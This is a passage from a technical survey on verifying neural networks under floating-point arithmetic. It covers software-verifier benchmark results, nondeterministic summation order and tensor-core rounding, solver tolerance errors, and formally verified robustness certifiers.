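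CBMC's 305 correct "unsafe" verdicts may overstate its ability. Manino and colleagues compared the verdicts with the known answers but did not require the counterexamples to be genuine. A tool that reports an impossible counterexample is still marked correct if the program contains a different, real violation.

The success rate fell steeply from single layers to whole networks.

| Category | Programs | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong | ESBMC correct | Correct, average tool |
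|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 7 | 72 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 | 33 | 27 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 | 33 | 25 | 16% |
| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | 55 | 0 | 16 | 10% |
| Networks that encode Boolean formulas | 96 | 41 | 24 | 16 | 8% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 45 | 0 | 6 | 7% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 6% |
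| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, and their networks have only two or three hidden layers with 32 to 256 neurons each. The figure for reinforcement learning is 3 percent because CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs and the other seven tools solved none.

Even the 42 percent figure for single layers is for very small layers, with two to ten values. The failures have three causes, each of which needs a different remedy: missing definitions of library functions, bugs in the tools, and the size of the formulas.

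### Missing definitions of library functions

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities) need exponentials. C programs get these from the standard mathematical library, math.h, whose results can differ between systems. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic and square roots, but only recommends that programming languages provide functions such as exp and sin. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that mainstream compilers use a variety of algorithms that round only approximately.

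The C source of a sigmoid network therefore does not fully determine its output. A verifier can handle a call to exp in several ways:

- It can stop. The logs of 2LS show that it looks for a list of mathematical functions and returns "unknown" if it finds one.
- It can allow the function to return any value, perhaps within a range. CBMC does this for most mathematical functions, and limits cosine to values between −1 and 1.
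- It can use a particular implementation. ESBMC has parts of an open-source library called MUSL built in.

The second approach explains most of CBMC's wrong verdicts. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), never exceeds 1. If a verifier allows exp to return −0.5, the sigmoid becomes 1/0.5 = 2, and the verifier reports a violation that no real library would cause. Kroening and colleagues explain that CBMC's built-in definitions often allow more behaviour than the C standard to support sound proofs. A "safe" verdict then holds for any library whose results fall within the allowed range, but an "unsafe" verdict may not apply to any actual library.

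As a remedy, Manino and colleagues tried adding the source code of the mathematical functions to each program. They tested MUSL, whose results have small errors, and CORE-MATH, whose functions round correctly. Although only 180 of the 912 programs call such functions, adding the code changed the totals greatly.

| Tool | No source added: correct / wrong | MUSL: correct / wrong | CORE-MATH: correct / wrong |
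|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |

Across all eight tools, the number of correct verdicts fell by about a tenth, but the number of wrong verdicts fell by more than half. With MUSL, CBMC lost 96 of its 121 wrong verdicts and only 17 correct ones. Manino and colleagues summarise these results in their abstract as "no visible improvements", which is true only of the number of correct verdicts.

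The extra code also makes the formulas larger, which probably explains why ESBMC solved fewer programs. CORE-MATH slowed ESBMC down more than MUSL did. Many CORE-MATH functions calculate in float64 and then round to float32, and float64 circuits are much larger. PeSCo and CPAchecker could analyse programs they had previously rejected, but with MUSL most of their additional verdicts were wrong. UAutomizer and DIVINE stopped giving any verdicts with either library.

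Adding the library's source code also limits the proof to programs that use the same library on the deployed device. A developer can ensure this on a microcontroller by compiling the library together with the network.

### Bugs in the verifiers

CBMC gave 24 wrong verdicts on the ReLU networks that encode Boolean formulas. These networks call no mathematical functions, so missing definitions cannot explain the errors. When Manino and colleagues ran the networks on CBMC's counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the property. All ten of PeSCo's false certificates were also in this category. The exact causes are unknown, but a sound and exact analysis of the C program would make neither kind of error.

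The history of ESBMC shows how long such errors can go unnoticed. Manino and colleagues ran each year's competition version on the same 912 programs.

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
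| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

In 2022 the tool's number of correct verdicts doubled, but only because it was returning "safe" far too often, and 40 percent of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. The cause was an error in its implementation of *k-induction*, a method for proving properties of loops without fully unrolling them. The developers discovered the error only after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench in 2023.

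Earlier tests had not revealed these problems. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2020) reported that ESBMC's new floating-point encoding produced no wrong answers on its test programs. ESBMC's 2020 competition version gives 123 wrong answers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, though the encoding may not be the cause.

For the same reason, the absence of wrong verdicts in 2024 does not show that ESBMC was free of bugs. Beyer and Strejček (2026) explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that SV-COMP entrants can inspect their results and repair their tools before the final run. The first NeuroCodeBench was part of the 2024 competition, so developers had already seen about two thirds of the programs in the second version. The ten wrong verdicts in 2025 were again false certificates. In 2026 there were no wrong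 verdicts, but there were only half as many correct ones, and all 798 remaining programs timed out.

SV-COMP also requires verifiers to back many verdicts with a *witness*, a record that another program can check. But according to Beyer and Strejček, the 2026 competition accepted no witnesses for "safe" verdicts in its floating-point category. ESBMC scored highest in that category, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points (SV-COMP, 2026). CBMC and Pinaka, which took part without active support from their developers, scored −785 and −351. The category contains many kinds of floating-point programs, so these scores do not measure performance on neural networks alone.

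### Formula size

Most of the benchmark would remain unsolved even if the library definitions were correct and the tools had no bugs. ESBMC accepted every program, and all 750 of its failures were due to running out of time or memory.

It scaled poorly. Among the networks with a known Lipschitz constant, it proved none safe that had more than four neurons per layer (about 80 parameters), and its only results for these wider networks were violations. It solved all 12 problems based on Boolean formulas with five variables, whose networks have about 120 to 320 parameters, but only four of the 12 with eight variables. In the polynomial category, it solved only the six simplest of the 96 problems.

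For the larger networks, the solver may never have started. ESBMC's memory use grew with network size up to about 6,000 parameters, then dropped to almost nothing. Manino and colleagues believe that the 900-second limit expired while the tool was still unrolling the program, which takes less memory than solving. If so, a faster SAT solver would not help with these programs.

### Could specialised procedures close the gap?

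Manino and colleagues conclude that software verifiers need special procedures for neural networks and native support for mathematical functions. They plan to adapt linear bounds and branch-and-bound to floating-point arithmetic.

Bit-precise tools seem likely to improve considerably. Interval analysis greatly helped the bit-vector checks of Henzinger and colleagues, and GPUPoly already bounds float rounding in networks much larger than any that ESBMC can verify. A combined tool could use such bounds to settle the easy cases and translate only the rest into bit-level formulas. This would help least when the safety margin is as small as the rounding error, because the bounds would prove little and the exact formula would still be large.

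A software verifier has to recover the network's structure from the code before it can use linear bounds efficiently, because unrolling turns a matrix multiplication into thousands of separate assignments. A network verifier keeps this structure but lacks the details of the implementation.

Cordeiro and colleagues see this as a programming-language problem. They list five features that a verification system should have: a precise meaning for its specifications, a link between real-world quantities and the network's inputs, a guarantee that covers the implementation, proofs that others can check, and support for training. In their assessment, CBMC and ESBMC give specifications a precise meaning and provide guarantees that cover the implementation, and CBMC also has some support for checkable proofs. They credit α,β-CROWN with none of the five features.

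Their ideal is a single language with *dependent types*, in which a type can include a property that the compiler checks, such as the length of a vector. A type for real numbers could require addition to be associative. The compiler would then reject float32 as a substitute, because there is no proof that float32 addition is associative. A specification meant for float32 would have to use only properties that float32 has. But the guarantee would not hold if the program called an unverified library for fast matrix multiplication, so someone would have to verify these libraries or generate new ones from the specification.

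Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this would struggle to compete with established tools, and that checking such types efficiently is still difficult. As a short-term step, they propose formal interfaces between existing tools that specify precisely what each tool assumes and guarantees, ideally with a proof.

With such interfaces, a software verifier could prove that the C code for each layer keeps its output within stated bounds, and a network verifier could combine these bounds into a proof about the whole network. ESBMC gave correct verdicts on 72 of 86 single-layer programs, which makes this plausible, but it would first have to handle layers with hundreds of values instead of ten.

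## What if the order of operations or the hardware is not known?

A verifier that checks C code can read the order of the additions from the source. But most networks reach the verifier as ONNX files and later run on parallel hardware, through libraries that determine the order. The same file can therefore be executed in many ways, and a property proved for one execution may not hold for another.

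### One file, many executions

A graphics processor adds a thousand products quickly by dividing them among many threads, each of which adds its share, and then combining the partial sums. The order of the additions often depends on the hardware (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*). Some routines add each partial sum as soon as its thread finishes, so even two runs on the same machine can give different results.

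Park and colleagues describe an order as a list of pairs. At each step, the processor replaces the two numbers in a pair with their rounded sum. Three terms can be added in three orders, and in the three-term neuron any two of them give different results on at least one toy input.

| Order | x = 0.375 | x = 0.4375 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25 + x) − 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.25 − 1.25) + x | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
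| (x − 1.25) + 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four terms can be added in 15 different orders, and ten terms in over 34 million. A typical hidden neuron in ACAS Xu has 50 inputs, which can be added in about 3 × 10⁷⁶ orders, so a verifier cannot try them all.

The batch size can also change the order of operations. Libraries choose a matrix-multiplication routine based on the sizes of the matrices, which depend on how many inputs the network processes together. A photograph can therefore get slightly different scores when it is processed alone and when it is in a batch of 64. For convolutions, a library may switch to a different algorithm, such as Winograd's or one based on the fast Fourier transform, and Manino and colleagues note that this also changes the outputs.

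Other details, such as whether the processor uses a fused multiply-add, affect single operations. In the toy format, 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.5625, which rounds to 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 in a separate step gives 0. The fused operation keeps the exact product and returns 0.0625. Some software also replaces subnormal results with zero. TensorFlow does this in float32, so Murray ran the test networks one operation at a time in NumPy instead.

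An ONNX file does not specify the order of operations or the hardware. Roy and colleagues designed VNN-LIB 2.0 to work despite this, by leaving the meaning of a network to a separate component called a *network theory*. Among other things, the network theory has to assign one mathematical function to each output of a network. This works when the arithmetic is modelled with real numbers, but a float32 file that leaves the order open corresponds to a set of functions, one for each possible execution. Anyone writing a network theory for ONNX therefore has to choose one execution or find another way to represent the set.

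A working group has been developing a more precise version of ONNX for safety-related uses since 2024, but in 2026 Roy and colleagues knew of no release date. In *SONNX*, a talk about the group's work, Jenn explains that turning a trained model into a program must preserve the model's intended meaning, and that ONNX has limitations when certification requires this. The group's formal specifications, published for some operators, have two levels. The upper level defines each operator mathematically without describing its implementation, so a proof that uses only this level still concerns the real-number model.

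### An enclosure for the wrong order

Suppose a verifier computes an enclosure for the three-term neuron in the order (1.25 − 1.25) + x, with x between 0.375 and 0.5. The constants cancel exactly, so the result is [0.375, 0.5], and the verifier reports that the output is always at least 0.3125. But if the processor adds from left to right, the output at x = 0.375 is 0.25, outside the enclosure. Outward rounding does not help, because no step in the verifier's order needs rounding.

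The same thing happens in float64. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³. Above 2⁵³, float64 contains only every second integer. Adding the two ones first gives exactly 2⁵³ + 2, and the outward-rounded interval contains only that number. Adding the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time loses both and gives 2⁵³. The interval for this second order runs from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and contains both results.

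*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, makes this a general argument about interval analysis. Outward-rounded intervals are sound for the execution as long as the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the processor. If the processor may use a different order, its result can fall outside the interval, even though the interval is still sound for the real-number model.

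One might hope to find an order whose interval is wide enough to cover all the others, for example by sorting the terms. Szász and colleagues report that simple sorting rules do not work, and the toy format shows why:

- Starting with the smallest magnitudes fails for 1, 0.125 and 0.125. The small terms add up to 0.25 and the interval is [1.25, 1.25], but an execution that starts with 1 rounds both of them away and returns 1.
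- Starting with the largest magnitudes fails for the three-term neuron, because 1.25 and −1.25 cancel before anything rounds.
- Going from the highest signed value to the lowest covers both of these examples, but fails for −1, −0.125 and −0.125.

A verifier could cover every order of addition by computing an interval for each subset of the terms. For every way to split a subset in two, it would add the intervals of the two parts, then merge the results. For the three-term neuron at x = 0.375, the three possible final additions give [0.25, 0.5], [0.375, 0.375] and [0.375, 0.375], so the merged interval is [0.25, 0.5]. This contains the output of every order, but fifty terms have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Szász and colleagues argue more generally that verification that is sound for the execution is computationally much harder than verification that is sound for the real-number model.

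They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on how the machine computes. Every verifier missed the behaviour that depended on numerical precision and the hardest of the cases that depended on the order of addition. These failures refute the claim that the tools are sound for any execution. They do not show how often ordinary networks cause such errors, because Szász and colleagues designed the test networks to mislead the tools. The evidence suggests a smaller problem in ordinary float32 networks. When Manino and colleagues replayed competition counterexamples in C, for instance, nearly all the verdicts stayed the same.

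In February 2026, Szász announced an algorithm that handles non-associative addition and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the announcement, these verifiers are the only tools that can bound the order- and precision-dependent behaviour in these tests. The work was still being prepared for publication, and the announcement gives no details of the algorithm, its running time or the size of the networks it can handle.

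### Bounds that hold for every order

The classical bound on the error of an n-term sum holds for every order of summation, but it is loose. For the three-term neuron at x = 0.375, it allows an error of up to 0.96, which gives an enclosure of about [−0.58, 1.33]. The three orders produce only 0.25 and 0.375. The output is therefore at least 0.2 in every order, but the bound is too loose to prove this.

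Partial knowledge of the order can tighten the bound. A term picks up one rounding error for each addition between it and the total. If the processor adds 1,024 terms from left to right, the first term goes through 1,023 additions. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, every term goes through only ten. The bound is then about a hundred times smaller, whichever terms the processor pairs up. *TAO* (2025) derives the worst-case bound for sequential addition and a bound that holds only with high probability. The second bound cannot support an unconditional certificate, because a proof must also cover unlikely combinations of rounding errors.

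Murray's certifier uses the classical bound, and Murray states that it covers any implementation of a dot product, whatever the order of operations. A textbook theorem supports this, but the machine-checked proof assumes sequential addition. For other orders, the certificate therefore depends on the theorem, which Murray cites but did not check in Rocq.

The claim also concerns only the dot product, not the whole neuron. Murray assumes the processor adds the bias at the end, and allows for one rounding error in that addition. Some routines instead start the sum with the bias, which can then pick up a rounding error at every later addition. This could matter for networks with large biases, such as the ones Murray deliberately altered. Treating the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1 would cover these routines too.

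Within these limits, a certificate computed on one machine also holds on another. The certifier measures the margin at x on one machine and subtracts E, the allowance for rounding at x, to get a lower bound on the exact margin. The exact margin is the same for all machines, and the second allowance, E′, covers rounding at every input in the ball for any order of operations. The deployed machine can therefore use a different order from the test machine. The version with float64 measurements also allows this, because it uses the measured float32 error only to bound the exact margin at x.

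The toy format has a unit roundoff of 1/8, so it makes the classical bound look worse than it is in practice. In float32, Murray's certifier lost few certificates on most of the test sets.

### Matrix units that do not follow IEEE 754

A bound that holds for every order of operations still assumes that each operation rounds correctly, but the matrix units in modern graphics processors do not work this way. NVIDIA's version, called *tensor cores*, multiplies small matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the products in roughly 32-bit precision. NVIDIA's documentation does not specify the "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs".

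Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, worked out the missing details for three generations of graphics cards, Volta, Turing and Ampere. They wrote possible designs as SMT formulas and asked a solver for inputs on which two designs would give different results. They then ran these inputs on real cards to see which design matched. In the resulting model, a tensor core computes part of a dot product as follows:

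1. It multiplies the pairs of float16 numbers exactly. Each significand has 11 bits, so the product fits into the 24 bits of a float32 significand.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other significands to the right to match this exponent and discards the bits that no longer fit. Ampere keeps one of these bits.
4. It adds all the terms without rounding in between, using a few extra bits for carries.
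5. It converts the sum to the standard layout and cuts off any bits that do not fit.

After step 3, all the terms are multiples of the same unit, so the order of the additions in step 4 does not affect the result. However, Volta and Turing process only four products at a time, and Ampere eight. A neuron with 3,072 inputs therefore needs 768 groups of products on Volta, and the library still determines which products are grouped together and the order in which the groups are processed.

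For example, in the three-term neuron, a toy version of this unit with three-bit significands shifts x two places to align it with 1.25 and drops the bits after the second binary place. Both 0.375 and 0.4375 become 0.25, so the outputs for the three toy inputs are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. No order of correctly rounded additions gives an output of 0.25 at x = 0.4375.

The unit's error can also exceed the classical bound. For 1 + 0.1875, it drops the smaller number and returns 1. The error is 0.1875, but the bound for two terms is at most 0.17. Murray shows that doubling the unit roundoff extends the theory to rounding modes that always round in one direction, but leaves hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

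Valpey and colleagues found that Volta does not always round towards zero, although earlier researchers had concluded from hand-made tests that it does. Rounding 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ towards zero should give the next float32 number below 2, but Volta and Turing return 2 because aligning the terms discards all the bits of the small one. A proof based on the earlier description would therefore have modelled the hardware slightly incorrectly.

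The differences between generations can affect an application's results. One program for computing Fourier transforms had an average relative error of about 1.5 percent on Volta and 1 percent on Ampere. A program can also stop using the tensor cores when it moves to a new card. On Ampere, one instruction that Volta runs on its tensor cores becomes a series of fused multiply-adds, which run on different circuits with different rounding.

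The formal model lets a verifier analyse such hardware, but it is based on experiments rather than NVIDIA's designs. The solvers could not confirm the number of extra carry bits in Ampere within six hours. Preliminary tests indicate that Hopper, a later generation, may keep even more of the shifted bits, so the model needs new tests for each new design.

### Why exact proofs are the most exposed

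A bit-blasted formula describes one machine exactly, so the verification result can depend on any detail of that machine. Suppose x is between 0.4375 and 0.5 and the output of the three-term neuron must be at least 0.5. The next table compares the verification results from three kinds of model with the behaviour of four machines.

| Model or machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Real-number model | Unsafe at x = 0.4375 |
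| Bounded rounding | Unknown |
| Bit-blasted, (1.25 + x) − 1.25 | Safe |
| Machine that computes (1.25 + x) − 1.25 | Output always 0.5 |
| Machine that computes (x − 1.25) + 1.25 | Output always 0.5 |
| Machine that computes (1.25 − 1.25) + x | Output as low as 0.4375 |
| Machine that aligns and truncates | Output as low as 0.25 |

The bit-blasted proof contains no error, but it is a false certificate for two of the four machines. The property happens to hold on the first machine because 1.25 + 0.4375 = 1.6875 rounds up to 1.75, and only the exact formula is precise enough to capture this rounding. A bounded formula proves fewer properties, but its proofs cover every machine whose errors stay within the bound.

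The user can check an "unsafe" verdict by running the counterexample on the deployed machine, but can rely on a "safe" verdict only if the description of the machine is accurate.

A verifier could in principle describe several machines in one formula by adding a variable that selects the order of operations, but this is practical only for very short sums. It could also try to prove that two implementations always agree, so that a proof about one applies to the other. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not do this for matrix-multiplication algorithms once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Two such algorithms also often do not agree exactly in floating-point arithmetic.

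Even C source code may not fully determine the result of a computation. By default, the compiler GCC can merge a multiplication and an addition into one fused operation if the processor supports it. Other settings allow it to reorder sums. Anyone who verifies the source code therefore has to compile it with settings that preserve the rounding assumed in the verification, or verify the compiled program instead.

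The standard floating-point theory of SMT solvers contains only IEEE 754 operations, so Valpey and colleagues had to build the multi-term addition of tensor cores from bit-vectors. They used their model to compare two methods for multiplying float32 matrices on tensor cores. In under five minutes, the solver found an input for which the supposedly more accurate method was less accurate. This shows that exact reasoning about such hardware is feasible for a single short dot product, but a whole network is much larger.

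### Fixing or specifying the execution

A developer can restrict the deployed network to one execution so that the verifier does not have to cover every possible one. Libraries such as PyTorch have settings that allow only deterministic routines, which are usually slower but give the same result on repeated runs on the same machine. Verification still requires knowing which order the routine uses, and a new library version or processor can change it. The batch size must also stay fixed unless the routine uses the same order for every batch size.

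Hwang and colleagues assume left-to-right addition in their universality theorem, but Park and colleagues prove that networks with suitable activation functions can represent any function exactly under any fixed order. Their theorem also allows activation functions with small rounding errors, as in real mathematical libraries. But the networks may need different weights for different orders, so the theorem does not help someone who moves a finished network to another machine.

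Another approach is to change the arithmetic so that the order no longer matters. Floating-point arithmetic makes neural networks for aircraft harder to certify, so Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), at Airbus, compared summation and dot-product algorithms and considered alternative number formats. One known technique is to add all the products exactly in a very wide register and round once at the end. For the three-term neuron, a register that stores values in sixteenths computes 20 + 6 − 20 = 6 sixteenths, or 0.375, in every order.

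The width of the register depends on the format. Products of float32 numbers are multiples of 2⁻²⁹⁸ and can be almost as large as 2²⁵⁶, so the register needs about 554 bits, plus a few for the sign and carries. For the 8-bit format with five exponent bits and two fraction bits, about 64 bits are enough. Rounding only once per neuron would also make verification easier, because the error allowance would no longer grow with the number of inputs.

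Integer networks also give the same result whatever the order of addition, on ordinary hardware, provided their sums do not overflow. The verifier then only needs to know how the network rescales, rounds and clamps each sum. Some specifications aim to fix these details. ML Platform's *TOSA Specification* defines a small set of operations for machine-learning compilers, and one of its goals is to describe precisely the numerical behaviour of each one, including precision, saturation and scaling for quantised numbers. If a processor follows such a description exactly, a proof based on the description applies to that processor without further assumptions about the hardware.

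*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes running the network in exact arithmetic, so that a proof about the real-number model would apply directly to the device. To limit the amount of computation, the device computes each number in blocks, starting with the most significant one, and stops as soon as no further blocks are needed. For example, a ReLU returns zero for any negative input, so if the first digits of a sum already show that it lies between −3 and −2, the device can return zero without computing the rest.

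They tested the idea on an image classifier, using 8-bit floating-point numbers as blocks.

| Type of layer | Comparisons | Average blocks needed | More than one block needed | Most blocks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | 5.29 million | 1.004 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3.63 million | 1.229 | 18.3% | 1,151 |

Max pooling returns the largest of several values, so it has to compare the results of separate calculations. The comparisons that needed the most blocks were exact ties, where the early digits can't be used to tell which value is larger. A system with a strict time limit would have to allow for such cases, even though comparisons need close to one block on average.

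These figures count blocks, not running time. Kushner and colleagues report significant overhead in their software version and are still developing special hardware to reduce it. They also plan to build three copies of the circuits for the most significant blocks, because radiation or an attack can flip bits in a chip. A proof about the arithmetic does not cover bit flips during the calculation.

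## Can the verifier's own arithmetic be trusted?

Most verifiers calculate in float32 or float64 because exact arithmetic is slow. Their own rounding errors can make a "safe" verdict false, even for the real-number model and even if we know exactly how the deployed network rounds.

### How a verifier can miss a violation

A linear-programming solver cannot tell a tiny number from a rounding error, so it treats anything below a small threshold, its *tolerance*, as zero. Suppose a hidden neuron x takes values from 0 to 2,000, the network's output is 0.0001 − 10⁻⁷x, and the property is that the output is positive. To look for a violation, the verifier asks the solver for an x with

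0 ≤ x ≤ 2000 and 0.0001 − 10⁻⁷x ≤ 0.

Every x from 1,000 upwards is a solution. Suppose the solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and uses the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the permitted region. At the first corner, x = 0, the second constraint fails by 0.0001, which is a hundred times the tolerance, so the solver cannot accept the point. It then checks whether increasing x would help. Each unit of x reduces the shortfall by 10⁻⁷, which is below the tolerance, so the solver treats this rate as zero. It finds no direction that helps and reports "infeasible", and the verifier reports "safe".

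A commercial solver would probably rescale this problem first and solve it correctly. Rescaling is less reliable when a large network mixes very large and very small coefficients in the same equations.

Tolerances can also cause the opposite error, a false alarm. The solver would accept a point with an output of 5 × 10⁻⁷ as satisfying "output ≤ 0", but running the network on that point would show that it does not.

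Bound propagation needs no tolerances, but its rounding errors accumulate. In the earlier 1,000-term float32 sum, the error could reach 0.0006. If the exact lower bound on a margin is −0.0001, an error of that size could make the computed bound positive. Branch and bound discards a case as soon as its lower bound is positive, so one such error can remove the only case that contains a violation. A slightly wrong bound can also lead the verifier to treat a ReLU as always inactive and delete it, which matters if a later layer multiplies its output by a large weight.

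Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that someone can design a network to cause numerical errors that make a complete verifier's verdict radically wrong.

### Wrong verdicts on two small networks

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, looked for such errors in current tools. They chose nine problems of different sizes from SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark of 100 problems, half known to be safe and half known to be unsafe. Each network has a single hidden layer. They allowed five minutes per problem and switched off the tools' *attacks*, quick numerical searches for a counterexample that normally run before the proof search.

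| Tool | Correct | Wrong "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU (same results) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU (same results) | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong verdicts concern the same two small networks, for which NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET found counterexamples. In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark. Its settings there included attacks, which can find a counterexample before a faulty bound leads to a wrong verdict. That protection fails when the attack misses a violation.

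The experiment does not prove that rounding caused the errors. PyRAT rounds outwards on a CPU but not on a GPU. Running both versions on the two networks could have isolated the effect of rounding, but the CPU version timed out on both networks.

Tsao and Talbot also compared the commercial solver Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that uses outward-rounded intervals, on six equations with sines and cosines. For three of the six variables, Gurobi's value lay outside IBEX's interval, which is guaranteed to contain a solution. But each value was outside by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so this is weak evidence that Gurobi would give a wrong verdict about a ReLU network.

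### Directed rounding on a graphics processor

PyRAT's results show why verifiers often do without directed rounding. On a CPU, a program can switch the processor to rounding down, run ordinary code, and switch back. PyRAT does this so often that it settled only one of the nine problems in time. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives programs no control over the rounding mode, so a lower bound from a matrix product can be slightly too high. Developers can write their own GPU routines with directed rounding, as GPUPoly's did, but they lose the speed of the standard matrix libraries.

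Tsao and Talbot's JET combines directed rounding with a complete search on a GPU. It stores an interval for every input, neuron and output, and narrows these intervals by working forwards and backwards through the network. For example, if a and b are both between 0 and 1 and a violation requires a + b ≥ 1.5, then a and b must each be at least 0.5. JET represents a ReLU directly as a maximum, without the 0–1 variable that mixed-integer programming needs.

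When narrowing stops helping, JET runs the network at the midpoint of the current box of inputs. If the output violates the property, JET reports "unsafe". Otherwise it halves the box along its widest side and continues with both halves. If it can rule out every box, it reports "safe". If undecided boxes remain that are at most 10⁻⁶ wide, it reports "unknown".

Both problems that JET solved were unsafe, so the experiment did not test its "safe" verdicts. Their reliability depends on the method's design, which applies to the real-number model. The backward steps assume that subtraction undoes addition, which is not always true in rounded arithmetic. For example, suppose the three-term neuron is summed from left to right in the toy format, with x between 0.375 and 0.5, and the property is that its output is above 0.25. Outward rounding gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5, so only an output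 of exactly 0.25 would violate the property. Working backwards, the first sum must be 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, and x must be 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. This x is outside the permitted range, so the method reports "safe". The verdict is right for real numbers, but in the toy format the neuron returns 0.25 at x = 0.375, which violates the property.

### Exact fractions

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe the certifier whose certificates Murray later refuted for float32 networks. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in proof tool and compiles real numbers to exact fractions. Dafny checked a proof that every output the program certifies is robust in real arithmetic.

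Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. One was a rounding error that gave some networks with tiny weights a Lipschitz constant of zero. The other two were programming mistakes. The first made the program certify any output whose entries were all equal, at any radius. The second made it underestimate Lipschitz constants when a layer had small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited the second mistake by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The certifier then reported that 98.42 percent of MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Exact arithmetic alone would not have prevented the programming mistakes, which is a reason to verify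 the code as well.

The expensive step is to bound the spectral norm ‖M‖ of each weight matrix M, from which the certifier computes its Lipschitz constants. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so it can give too small a constant even without rounding. Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which approaches from above. It starts with A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

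Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easy to compute. Taking the square root of the Frobenius norm of Aₙ n times therefore gives an upper bound on ‖M‖. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.236 with no steps, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two.

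Exact fractions would get longer at every step, so the program rescales each matrix, truncates its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the truncation error. It does this once per network, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, whose first layer has 3,072 inputs. After that, it needs about 8 milliseconds per output. The certified shares were at most 0.3 percentage points below those from the unverified certifier.

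### Fast arithmetic with a tracked error

Murray removed most of this cost by running the matrix products in ordinary float64 and bounding their error. Suppose the float64 product N differs from the exact AᵀA by at most ξ, measured in the Frobenius norm. The program divides N by a scale factor c and rounds the result back to float64, which adds an error of at most t. If s is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the resulting matrix, then

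‖A‖ ≤ √(c(s + t + ξ/c)).

The program applies this formula once per step, from the last matrix back to the first. It computes the error terms with exact fractions and rounds the square roots up. Only the matrix products, which account for nearly all the computation, use float64.

For CIFAR-10, the computation took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, though on a newer laptop. Part of the gain comes from using MMᵀ where it is smaller than MᵀM. The two have the same spectral norm, but for the first layer MMᵀ has 512 rows instead of 3,072. On the three image networks, the bounds matched those computed with exact fractions to a relative difference of at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The Frobenius norm of M is also a safe bound, but Murray found that simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. These factors multiply across layers, so using such a formula would leave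 no certificates.

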